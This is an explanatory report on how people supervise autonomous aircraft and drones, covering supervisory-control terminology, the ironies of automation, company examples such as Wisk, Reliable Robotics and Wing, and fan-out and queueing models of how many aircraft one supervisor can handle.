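# Human supervisors of autonomous aviation and their training to recover from failures and cyber-attacks

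## From flying an aircraft to supervising it

In autonomous aviation, automatic systems operate aircraft and the vehicles that serve them at airports, carrying out most or all of a journey without anyone steering. A supervisor is a person who gives one or more of these vehicles high-level commands, monitors them and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots have been moving towards this kind of work since they got autopilots. More recently, the supervisor may sit hundreds of miles from the aircraft and have several to look after.

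Engineers call this work supervisory control. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024), a briefing on interruptions to people who watch several aircraft, gives the usual definition: the person sets goals for a computer from time to time and receives information back, while the computer runs an inner loop through sensors and controls. For example, the person gives an autopilot only a target height, such as 5,000 feet, and the autopilot repeatedly measures the height, compares it with the target and moves the control surfaces.

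### One flight, three arrangements

Suppose a single-engine freighter is carrying parcels to a town 150 miles away, and halfway there the oil pressure begins to fall. The table shows a typical division of the work, though the division varies between real operators.

| Task | Pilot on board | One remote pilot, one aircraft | One supervisor, several aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course, height and speed | Pilot or autopilot | Aircraft, on commands from the remote pilot | Aircraft |
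| Spotting other traffic | Pilot's eyes, helped by controllers | Sensors and data, which the remote pilot watches | Sensors and data, with alerts to the supervisor |
| Watching the engine | Pilot | Remote pilot, from figures on a screen | Software, with alerts to the supervisor |
| Talking to air traffic control | Pilot | Remote pilot | Supervisor or a colleague |
| Choosing where to go when the oil pressure falls | Pilot | Remote pilot | A plan loaded in advance, which the supervisor accepts or changes |

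A pilot on board may notice a problem before looking at a gauge, because the engine sounds different or she smells hot oil. She chooses a nearer airport, tells the controller and flies there.

A remote pilot is a person on the ground who is legally in command of an aircraft with no pilot on board, whether steering it or supervising it. The pilot works at a ground control station, which consists of the screens, software and radios used to watch and command aircraft. A data connection called the command link carries commands up and status information down, so the pilot sees falling oil pressure as a number, without noise or smell. The aircraft also flies beyond visual line of sight, meaning too far away for the pilot to see it. Detect and avoid, which means finding other aircraft by sensors or data and keeping clear of them, has to replace the lookout that a pilot on board would keep.

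When the command link fails, the aircraft follows a plan loaded in advance. This state is called lost link. The remote pilot remains in command but cannot send the aircraft commands until the link returns. Lost link and a closed landing site are both examples of contingencies, which are abnormal events for which someone has planned a response.

In the third arrangement the supervisor may be looking at a different aircraft when the pressure drops. This is an m:N operation, in which a team of m people share the supervision of N aircraft; 1:N means one person with N aircraft. Software has to notice the fault and raise an alert, and the aircraft may already be turning towards its alternate airport by the time anyone reads it. The supervisor then has to judge whether the stored plan suits the day, and what to do about the other aircraft in the meantime. One answer to the second problem is a handoff,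 the transfer of responsibility for an aircraft from one supervisor to another. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), the record of a NASA-sponsored forum of officials, companies and researchers, describes a plan at NASA's Langley centre to hand off the "unhealthy" aircraft, so that one person can concentrate on it. (The forum has since become the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, as DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026) reported.)

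The task of talking to controllers has been hard to reassign. A subgroup of the same forum named voice radio as a major limit on m:N flying, because traditional instrument flight links pilots and controllers one to one.

Job titles do not yet reflect the shift from flying to supervising, though Aerospace America reports that the industry increasingly uses "vehicle supervisor" for the person monitoring the aircraft remotely. eVTOL News compares the operator of a modern drone to a mission manager, who assigns the aircraft its tasks but does not manage its systems and, with small drones, has rarely had live data such as battery temperature. The skills have changed much more than the responsibility, since every arrangement still has a legal pilot in command, the person responsible for the safety of the flight.

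### In, on and over the loop

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has tried to give designers and regulators common terms for autonomy in aviation. As Aptima describes it, ASTM's draft guide used the phrases "agent in the loop", "on the loop", "over the loop" and "out of the loop" instead of numbered levels like those carmakers use. "Agent" is a sensible word because the guide is a method for dividing tasks between a pilot and the aircraft's own systems.

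*A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States* (Costello and Adams, 2023) summarises an older ASTM terminology standard that defines three of the four for humans. With a human in the loop, the system cannot do its job unless the person acts, as when a drone waits for approval before each evasive turn. With a human on the loop, the system has the authority to act alone, but the person can still guide it. For example, the drone turns by itself, and the operator can send it somewhere else. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

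"Over the loop" is less settled, as the working group summary lists the phrase without defining it. Its place between "on" and "out" suggests a person who sets goals and limits for a whole operation without following each action, such as a supervisor who closes a route to ten drones because of a thunderstorm. Specialists at the meeting were also asking "what loop?" The same supervisor may be in the loop for choosing an emergency landing site, on it for avoiding traffic and over it for routing, so the phrases mean little unless the task is specified.

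The finished guide, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), fits the second arrangement better than the third. Its task group assumed one pilot in command of one aircraft and did not explicitly consider m:N operations, but a note allows users to apply the methods to such operations if they judge them suitable.

Two other uses of "loop" cause confusion. Researchers who study human performance also call a person "out of the loop" who has the authority to intervene but has lost track of events. They are referring to the person's state of mind, whereas the ASTM phrase refers to a system's design. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation runs real vehicle electronics and software against a simulated flight, and the term does not refer to the operator's role.

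Costello and Adams also separate automated functions from autonomous ones. An automated function follows rules and always gives the same output for the same input. An autonomous function can work out a new course of action where no plan exists, and its exact behaviour may be impossible to predict. The distinction matters to a supervisor because spotting a wrong action depends on knowing what the right one would have been.

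### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why it is difficult to rely on people to handle what a machine cannot. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and automate what they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when things go wrong, and little support for doing them.

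Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

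Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Operators also need time to understand the current state of the system. Manual plant operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that time and acts on minimal information.

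People also struggle to monitor automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it can no longer compensate. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which need intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

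Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's studies, none of which involved a person supervising a fleet of drones. Her point about manual skill matters most for remote pilots who are still expected to fly, because a supervisor who cannot steer an aircraft cannot lose control of it through lack of practice. Her points about knowledge and awareness of the current situation seem, if anything, stronger for someone supervising several aircraft. She also singled out aircraft in flight as something people must stabilise and cannot simply shut down. This applies less to a small drone that can land in a field, but still applies fully to a loaded freighter.

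Bainbridge did allow, however, that operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice as part of normal work. If an aircraft needs human help once in 1,000 flight hours, a person supervising one aircraft would have to help about every 1,000 hours, and a person supervising ten would do so about every 100. Supervising more aircraft therefore restores some practice, but mostly with common problems, and almost no supervisor will ever face an emergency that occurs on one flight in a million.

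Training does not automatically solve the problem. Bainbridge's idea was that a solution can make its problem worse, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply it to training, procedures and design. Bainbridge had already noticed one such case, in which plants trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions did not cover.

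### Complacency and loss of situation awareness

People often confuse two effects of automation that need different remedies. One is complacency, a problem of conduct in which the supervisor checks too little because the system has worked well for so long. The other is loss of situation awareness, which is a problem of knowledge. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On the freighter, the supervisor would need to see the oil pressure fall, recognise a leak, and realise that the engine may stop before the aircraft reaches the airport.

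Complacency can reduce a supervisor's awareness, but even a conscientious supervisor can lack it. Someone who has just accepted a handoff may be fully alert and still know little about the aircraft. Interruptions can also reduce awareness. Chancey and Politowicz cite an experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues in which students watched up to three videos at once. Students who were interrupted understood the situation less well, although their perception of its separate elements was not measurably worse.

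Workload, the mental effort a task demands, affects both. Researchers often measure it with NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration. Awareness can fall when workload is high, because tasks compete for attention. Chancey and Politowicz note that it can also fall when workload is low, because people become bored and complacent. A supervisor may have little to do for hours and then suddenly have a lot to do.

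Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested awareness during sudden hazards. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, using screens, a vibrating vest or both, while up to three other vehicles approached. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where hazards could come from fourteen positions at three heights, than with the car, where they could come from eight positions on one level. The drop in awareness came from greater demands and poorer understanding, not from a smaller supply of attention. Participants seem to have lost awareness without becoming complacent. But they rated themselves, and the hazards began after about ten seconds of quiet, so the experiment cannot show how four uneventful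 hours would affect awareness.

Alarms and regular tasks can counter complacency, but a supervisor who is paying attention and still does not understand the situation needs a clearer display, a proper briefing or more time.

### Failures and attacks

A failure happens when a part stops working or gives a wrong result, such as when a pump wears out, a radio breaks, or a program computes the wrong height. In an attack, someone deliberately makes the system stop working or give false information. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, such as satellite navigation, so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, so it reports the wrong position or time.

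A failure and a cyber-attack can look alike to a supervisor at first. An aircraft's position may vanish from the screen because an antenna has broken or because someone is jamming the signal. After a failure, the supervisor can usually trust the instruments that still agree with one another and follow the procedure for the failed part. After an attack, instruments that look normal may be showing false readings, and the interference may return or affect several aircraft at once, so the supervisor first has to find information that the attacker has not tampered with.

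A failure or a cyber-attack may force a manual fallback, in which people continue the work by hand, usually more slowly, because an automated system has stopped or they cannot trust it. Planning for attacks lags behind planning for failures. At the 2025 meeting, one group listed hacking and satellite navigation among the weaknesses that a whole fleet can share, while another listed cybersecurity for future consideration. The ASTM guide does not cover cybersecurity for onboard equipment or command links.

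### What flies with no pilot on board in late 2026

Small drones already do routine work. According to Aptima, by July 2025 seven companies were delivering goods in the United States under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approvals, Europe had delivery and inspection flights, and New Zealand had crop-spraying drones. Armed forces also supervise several drones at a time. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that Part 108, the general American rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

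Larger civil aircraft are mostly still in trials. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reported on 1 December that the FAA had not certified any eVTOLs (electric aircraft that take off vertically). In August the helicopter company Bristow flew Elroy Air's cargo aircraft in a demonstration in Louisiana with nobody on board. Joby and Reliable Robotics have flown automated Cessna Caravans supervised from the ground, but each kept a safety pilot in the cockpit. The safety pilot never touched the controls on Joby's 3,199-mile flight from California to North Carolina, described in AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026).

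China has gone furthest in carrying passengers without a pilot. The manufacturer EHang has made more than 5,000 such flights in Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). The aircraft and its operator hold all the required certificates, but *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reported in August that the service was still a trial, without final approval to sell tickets to the public.

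## What ground supervisors of autonomous aircraft do

A ground supervisor's job begins well before an aircraft takes off and ends after its motors stop. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes each step for electric air taxis like those that Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, is developing. The document is a plan for 2028 to 2032, and Wisk is still testing its aircraft. Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) reported the current model's first flight in January, and AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reported in November that the company had opened a site for testing landings without GPS.

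### A flight from preparation to shutdown

In Boeing's plan, a fleet manager uses forecasts of passenger demand to schedule a flight. The manager reserves a landing pad and a gate at each vertiport (a small airport for aircraft that take off vertically) and files a flight plan with air traffic control. A file called the mission intent holds all the details, including the route and timing, the energy the flight should use, the reserves, the alternate landing sites and the planned responses to contingencies. The manager updates this file with the latest weather shortly before departure.

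The supervisor reviews the file and accepts or rejects it. During this review, the supervisor can check the contingency settings, for example whether the alternate site is still open and whether the battery would get the aircraft there in that day's wind. A supervisor who accepts the file takes legal responsibility for the flight and then uploads the file to the aircraft.

A ground crew at the vertiport does the physical checks. The supervisor confirms from the workstation that the crew and the automatic tests have checked the battery, the aircraft's configuration and its systems, and that the passengers have had a safety briefing. The workstation checks for signs of digital interference.

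Once the vertiport manager gives permission, the ground crew tows the aircraft to the pad. The supervisor asks air traffic control for a clearance covering the whole flight, checks that the outside data and communication services along the route are available, and sends a signal authorising takeoff. The aircraft then takes off by itself within its time window. If it misses the window, the fleet manager, the vertiport manager and the controllers agree on a new one.

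During a flight, which lasts half an hour or less, software compares the aircraft's progress with the plan and tracks the wind, the aircraft's health and its remaining energy. Boeing gives this comparison to software because people are poor at simple monitoring, a weakness Bainbridge described in plant operators. The supervisor gets an alert when a deviation is large enough to matter, for example when a headwind delays the aircraft enough to disrupt the traffic behind it.

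If there is time to plan a route change, the fleet manager coordinates it with air traffic control, and the supervisor approves and uploads the new plan. If a controller wants an immediate change, the supervisor sends the aircraft a new heading or altitude directly, much as an airline pilot enters one on an autopilot panel. Boeing expects such immediate changes to be rare, because its routes would keep air taxis away from other traffic. It also suggests giving the supervisor fewer aircraft during this kind of work.

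Before an aircraft lands, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and air traffic control confirm that its landing slot is still available. If a broken-down aircraft is blocking the pad, the vertiport manager withholds landing instructions, and the supervisor has to choose whether to put the incoming aircraft in a holding pattern, delay its arrival or divert it to another vertiport. The supervisor must decide quickly because electric aircraft have little energy to spare for hovering or detours.

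After touchdown the aircraft switches off its motors. The supervisor tells the ground crew and the fleet manager that it has landed, confirms with the crew that the aircraft has disarmed itself, and makes sure air traffic control can close the flight plan. After the last checks and a report to the fleet manager, the supervisor disconnects the command link and is no longer responsible for the aircraft.

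### Wisk's multi-vehicle supervisor

Wisk calls its ground supervisors multi-vehicle supervisors. Boeing plans to have each one supervise up to three aircraft, a ratio that Wisk (2026) has simulated with NASA. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* explains that the supervisor has no stick or pedals and cannot fly the aircraft remotely. The supervisor can send an aircraft to another landing site, redirect it when an air traffic controller asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing before a problem becomes an emergency. The aircraft works out how to carry out the command. Boeing's version also lets the supervisor choose other routes from a database.

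The workstation shows each aircraft's position and speed, the weather, traffic flow, vertiport reservations and cybersecurity warnings. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* adds that the company ranks alerts by priority, so a supervisor with three aircraft knows which one to look at first.

Automatic systems keep the aircraft stable, steer it clear of other traffic and respond first to failures, such as a faulty motor or the loss of GPS. They also divert the aircraft if it no longer has enough energy to reach its destination. The supervisor can override most of these responses while the command link works, but the aircraft avoids other traffic without waiting for approval.

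Boeing describes stability control as "human-over-the-loop", meaning that nobody can intervene. In the older ASTM terminology, this would be "out of the loop". Boeing also uses its term inconsistently, since it places the supervisor "over the loop" for avoiding traffic but says elsewhere that the supervisor may intervene in that task.

Radio is a difficulty with three aircraft because two controllers may call the same supervisor at once. Boeing regards this as unusual but normal. Its possible remedies include a single button that acknowledges an instruction and carries it out, and handoffs between supervisors so that each deals with only one controller's sector. Wisk has tested how supervisors, both pilots and non-pilots, handle commands from several controllers. It reports only that some changes to the display and procedures improved performance a lot and others moderately. It gives no figures,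 so nobody outside the company can tell how big the problem was before the changes.

Several other people share the work:

- **The fleet manager** formally serves as the flight dispatcher and looks after the whole fleet, for instance when a storm closes several routes at once.
- **The vertiport manager** controls movement on the ground and the use of landing pads. Authority over the airspace stays with air traffic control.
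- **The ground crew** tows, checks, charges and loads the aircraft.
- **Passenger staff** work both at the vertiport and in the operations centre, where they answer when someone on board presses the help button.

If a passenger had chest pains, for example, operations centre staff would talk to the passengers while the supervisor handled the diversion and the vertiport manager freed a pad. A colleague could take over the supervisor's other two aircraft. On an ordinary flight, the pilot would have to do or arrange most of this from the cockpit.

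### The remote pilot of Reliable Robotics' Caravan

Reliable Robotics, also in California, automates the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that often carries regional cargo. Its remote pilot looks after one aircraft, a job much closer to an ordinary pilot's. The aircraft will fly under instrument flight rules, in which controllers keep aircraft apart and issue clearances, such as permission to follow a route or to land. The remote pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety and for acting on those clearances (Reliable Robotics, 2026).

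Global Aerospace's *The Future of Autonomous Aircraft* (2024), an aviation insurer's interview with the Reliable executive Myles Goeller, describes how a remote pilot controls the aircraft. The pilot edits the route in a flight management system, the kind of computer that stores and follows an airliner's flight plan, and adjusts the flight path through a special panel. The pilot does not use a stick, rudder or throttle. If an air traffic controller says to turn west and descend to 5,000 feet, the remote pilot repeats the instruction over the radio and enters it for the autopilot to carry out.

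Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody on board for 12 minutes in 2023. AOPA's *Flying without a pilot*, an article from an American pilots' association, explains how Danah Tommalieh supervised it from about 60 miles away. Tommalieh is a commercial pilot and an engineer who had designed much of the interface, so she was unusually well prepared to use it. She had a menu of high-level commands. If another aircraft had strayed onto the runway, she could have told the Caravan to abandon its landing and fly another lap around the airport. Fortune (2020) described a similar command, a button that starts a whole takeoff sequence.

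Tommalieh pressed a push-to-talk button to speak to controllers. A satellite connection carried her voice to the aircraft, and the aircraft's radio broadcast it, so anyone on the frequency heard her as they would any other pilot. She could also hear everything a pilot in the cockpit would hear. Reliable is adding direct radio links between the ground and the aircraft for busy areas around airports, where even a short delay matters.

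During trials, the team often includes a safety pilot. One sat in the Caravan during a NASA-supported test at Hollister while the remote pilot directed the flight from Mountain View, according to NASA. In October 2026 Reliable began demonstrations at Albuquerque's main airport, which handles both military and civilian traffic (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). The company plans cargo flights from there to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was on board. This matters because a flight with a safety pilot can show that the remote pilot's commands work, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the remote pilot could manage an emergency alone.

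### The supervisor of a delivery fleet

Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Alphabet, calls its supervisors pilots in command. They watch many flights across a service area and do not need to intervene in an ordinary delivery. According to Wing's description, reprinted in UAS Vision's *Wing Unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for Drone Delivery*, the system plans the route each drone flies, checks its own health and flags problems.

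The pilots have no joystick and no live pictures from the drones, according to Gizmodo. They follow the drones on a map. Screens higher up on the wall show live video of the "nests" where the drones land and recharge, according to a caption in The Verge's *Alphabet's Wing shows off drone deliveries from new command center*. This video is useful after landing, when, according to DroneDJ, the pilots check whether each drone has settled properly on its charging pad and send a support worker to move it if it has not.

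In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six Wing pilots use Wing's real interface with simulated drones over the Dallas–Fort Worth area. One monitor showed the drones and a weather report. The other showed nearby crewed aircraft, which broadcast their own positions, and a chat window. The pilots could click on an aircraft for details, zoom and move the map, and pause operations, which stops further drones from setting off.

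Much of the job is watching the airspace. Eye tracking showed that the pilots looked most at the display of crewed aircraft and second most at their own drones. In the experiment, a helicopter or aeroplane would appear near the drones, and the pilot had to notice it, follow it and judge whether to pause.

The pilots also had to pause operations when the weather turned bad. The researchers replaced the weather report with one showing strong winds or low cloud. The pilots often took some time to notice, and a few still had not paused about two minutes later. This delay may be longer than in real work, because the researchers could not alter the live weather tools that Wing's pilots normally use and showed the report as plain text on a slide instead. But the pilots knew roughly when to expect a new report, and a change without an alarm was still easy to miss.

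Zipline, another delivery company, compares its operations centre to both an airline's control centre, where staff coordinate the response to a maintenance problem, and an air traffic control centre, because operators can track every drone in the fleet from start to finish. Like air traffic controllers, these operators do not fly the aircraft they track.

### The jobs compared

The table compares the three jobs above. It omits a natural fourth case, EHang's passenger flights in China, because there is little reliable public information on how EHang's ground crews divide the work.

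| | Wisk air taxi | Reliable Robotics Caravan | Wing delivery drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in late 2026 | Flight tests | Demonstration flights | Commercial deliveries |
| Aircraft per person | Up to three planned | One | Many |
| What the person sees | Positions, weather, energy, vertiport reservations, ranked alerts | Flight plan and aircraft systems; the pilot also hears the radio frequency | Map of drones, crewed aircraft, weather, chat, video of nests |
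| Main commands | Authorise takeoff, change route, set heading or height, divert, land as a precaution | Start takeoff, change flight plan or path, fly another lap | Pause operations, alter flights, send staff to a nest |
| What happens automatically | Stability, takeoff and landing, avoiding traffic, first response to failures | Taxi, takeoff, flight and landing | Route planning, flight, health checks |
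| Who talks to air traffic control | Supervisor | Remote pilot | Not a routine part of each delivery |
| Others on the team | Fleet manager, vertiport manager, ground crew, passenger staff | Safety pilot on board in some trials | Support workers at the nests |

Supervisors' commands get broader as the number of aircraft rises. Reliable's remote pilot can adjust the path of a single aircraft throughout its flight, whereas a Wing pilot's most important command, pausing deliveries, affects the whole operation. Pausing for one helicopter is safe but delays every customer in the area, so pilots are under some pressure not to do it unnecessarily.

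### The dispute over hand control

None of these supervisors can fly the aircraft by hand when something goes wrong. Wisk defends this by arguing that the aircraft should handle frequent and time-critical tasks, leaving the supervisor free for rare, complex decisions. It adds that computers already perform about 93 percent of the functions on an airliner, though that figure depends on what counts as a function.

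A better argument against giving supervisors a stick is that steering by hand requires a constant, nearly immediate exchange with the aircraft, and the command link can slow down or fail. The aircraft must therefore be able to fly and land safely by itself anyway. Supervisors would hardly ever use the stick, but would have to keep practising with it to avoid the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. A supervisor steering one air taxi by hand would also have little attention left for the other two.

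Global Aerospace argues for automation on the grounds that automatic safety systems could have prevented 68 to 71 percent of fatal accidents in small American aircraft. If that is right, it is a strong reason to give pilots better automation, but not to take away their controls, since a pilot can have both.

The main objection is that a menu of commands contains only the responses its designers thought of. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems, which disabled its normal flight controls. The crew had no procedure for this, but they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City. A supervisor whose only commands were "divert" and "land now" could not have improvised this. The accident later prompted NASA engineers to write software that could land an airliner using engine thrust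 alone.

Wisk tests its supervisors on abnormal situations in a simulator. This helps with known problems, but a simulator mostly presents situations that someone has anticipated.

A control stick on the ground would be less useful than one in the cockpit. Its signals would travel over the same link as the supervisor's other commands, and usually through the same flight computers, so it would be useless if either had failed. An aircraft with many rotors also needs a computer to keep it stable, whoever is steering.

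The freedom that commands give a supervisor seems more important than whether there is a control stick. A supervisor who can set any heading and height could steer around a hazard that nobody put in the database, while one who can only pick from stored routes is limited to what the designers expected. Boeing includes heading and height commands, but mainly for following controllers' instructions. It also sends every flight change through a single onboard system, which manages the flight plan, so a fault there could block the commands a supervisor would use to correct it.

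Companies whose supervisors no longer fly the aircraft by hand still disagree about which decisions to leave to people. Robert Rose, the head of Reliable Robotics, told AOPA that automation should handle basics such as keeping the wings level, but that people are best at deciding quickly where to put an aircraft down. Boeing would let the automation choose an emergency landing site while the supervisor watches. If the engine failed and the nearest stored site were crowded with people, Rose's remote pilot would already be choosing where to land, while Boeing's supervisor would have to notice the mistake and overrule the automation in time, perhaps while looking at another aircraft.

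Removing hand control also increases reliance on software, and a supervisor who cannot fly the aircraft has fewer ways to compensate if that software is wrong. Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit over rushed software*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that Wisk cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline, and that it then fired the manager who raised the problem internally.

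The objection that nobody can improvise at the controls is minor for a small drone delivering food, because a forced landing usually means losing only the drone and its cargo. It is serious for an air taxi carrying passengers. To answer it, Wisk has to show that its aircraft's quick, consistent reactions prevent more accidents than the inability to improvise causes.

### Airliners with fewer pilots

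Ground supervisors could also support airliners with fewer pilots, although the remaining pilot would normally keep the controls. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which would reduce the need for extra crew on long flights. A more ambitious proposal is to have only one pilot for the whole flight. In some versions, a person on the ground would help with checklists and radio calls, or take command of the automation if the pilot fell ill. This supervisor would be needed only occasionally, but would then have to catch up with the flight very quickly.

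The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of these ideas and published its results in 2025. The researchers found too little evidence that, with current cockpits, one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as two. They were concerned about a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and the resting pilot having to take over while still groggy. Help from the ground might reduce some of these risks, but a colleague in the next seat can see that the pilot has slumped over and take the controls at once.

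## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Wisk plans to have each supervisor oversee up to three air taxis, while a Wing pilot may oversee dozens of drones at once. Both numbers can be reasonable, because the limit depends on how often an aircraft needs human help and how long that help takes. Roboticists combined those two quantities in a formula in the early 2000s, and researchers are still correcting it.

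### The fan-out formula

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used the title term to mean the number of robots one person can operate at once. The usual formula for fan-out uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a supervisor can leave an aircraft alone before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long each intervention takes.

While one aircraft flies alone for NT seconds, the supervisor can help others, spending IT seconds on each. There is time for NT/IT of them, and adding the first aircraft gives the total:

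N = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly alone for 120 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds. After helping the first aircraft, the supervisor has time to help four others before the first needs help again, so one person can supervise N = 120/30 + 1 = 5 aircraft. But that keeps the supervisor busy every second, with no time to check the weather or answer a colleague.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the calculation also has to include the time aircraft spend waiting. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a student presentation on that work, list three kinds of wait. An aircraft waits while the supervisor solves its problem, while the supervisor deals with other aircraft, and while the supervisor has yet to respond to a new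 situation. With extra waiting time (WT), the formula becomes:

N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each intervention in the example also involves 30 seconds of waiting, N = 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3, so one person can supervise three aircraft instead of five.

Counting waiting time makes most sense when the wait takes up the supervisor's own time, for example because she has to work out what an aircraft has been doing since she last looked at it. If the aircraft is waiting because she is helping another one, the formula already includes that time as the other aircraft's interaction time. Counting it again adds a margin against delay, which may be sensible, but the result is no longer simply the number of aircraft she has time to supervise.

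In their simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times reduced the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67 percent, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the reduction was 36 percent. With these reductions, an estimate of five aircraft would fall to about three for the highly automated system and fewer than two in the worst case.

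Neglect time is also hard to measure. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that it mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. If an aircraft can fly alone for 120 seconds but its supervisor trusts it for only 60, she will check it twice as often as necessary, and the formula will give three aircraft instead of five. If she trusts it for 180 seconds, it will go without needed help for a minute. The paper also reports tests of people working with robots, in which the two most common versions of the formula overestimated how many robots a person could handle.

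The formula can also underestimate the number. A 2025 dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, criticises the older models for allowing only one-to-one interactions. Pausing Wing's deliveries, for example, takes no longer with 80 drones in the air than with eight.

### When several aircraft need help at once

The simple formula works only if requests for help arrive one after another. Suppose four aircraft can each fly alone for 180 seconds and then need 60 seconds of help. The formula gives 180/60 + 1 = 4, so one person should just manage. If the requests come a minute apart, no aircraft waits. If all four come at once, the first aircraft gets help immediately and the others wait 60, 120 and 180 seconds. The average wait is 90 seconds, but if the fourth aircraft's battery allows only two minutes of hovering, its passengers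 cannot wait three minutes for help.

Such coincidences are uncommon when the aircraft have unrelated problems. If each of the four needs a minute of help about once an hour, at random times, the chance that another will need help while the supervisor is helping the first is about 5 percent. But a thunderstorm, a closed vertiport or the loss of satellite navigation can affect every aircraft in the area, and then several will almost certainly need help at once. If the ratio of aircraft to supervisors is based on average demand, the supervisor has no spare time for this.

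A safer method starts with the longest wait an aircraft can tolerate. If each aircraft needs 60 seconds of help and none can wait more than 120 seconds, the limit is 120/60 + 1 = 3 aircraft. This is the fan-out formula with the tolerable wait in place of neglect time. Automation therefore helps most when it can keep an aircraft safe until the supervisor responds. An aircraft that can enter a holding pattern by itself and stay there for ten minutes is much easier to fit into a queue than one that needs a decision within thirty seconds.

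### Radio calls as a queue

Requests usually arrive at random, which queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can model. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler applied it to one remote pilot making radio calls for 4 to 12 air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven calls, for example to request departure or to report leaving an airport's control zone. The researchers took the length of the calls from recordings of pilots in an earlier experiment, where an exchange with a controller averaged about 14 seconds.

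The share of time the pilot is busy, written ρ, is the rate at which calls come up divided by the rate at which the pilot can complete them. The average wait before a call begins is then:

wait = average length of a call × ρ/(1 − ρ)

When the pilot is busy half the time, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1, so calls wait about 14 seconds. When the pilot is busy 80 percent of the time, it is 4, and they wait almost a minute. Saephan and Sadler simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft to find out how often calls would come up, with these average results:

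| Aircraft | Time the pilot is busy with calls | Wait before a call begins | Longest queue in half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the wait nearly ten times as long. In one simulated half-hour with 12 aircraft, the pilot handled calls for 11.5 minutes without a break.

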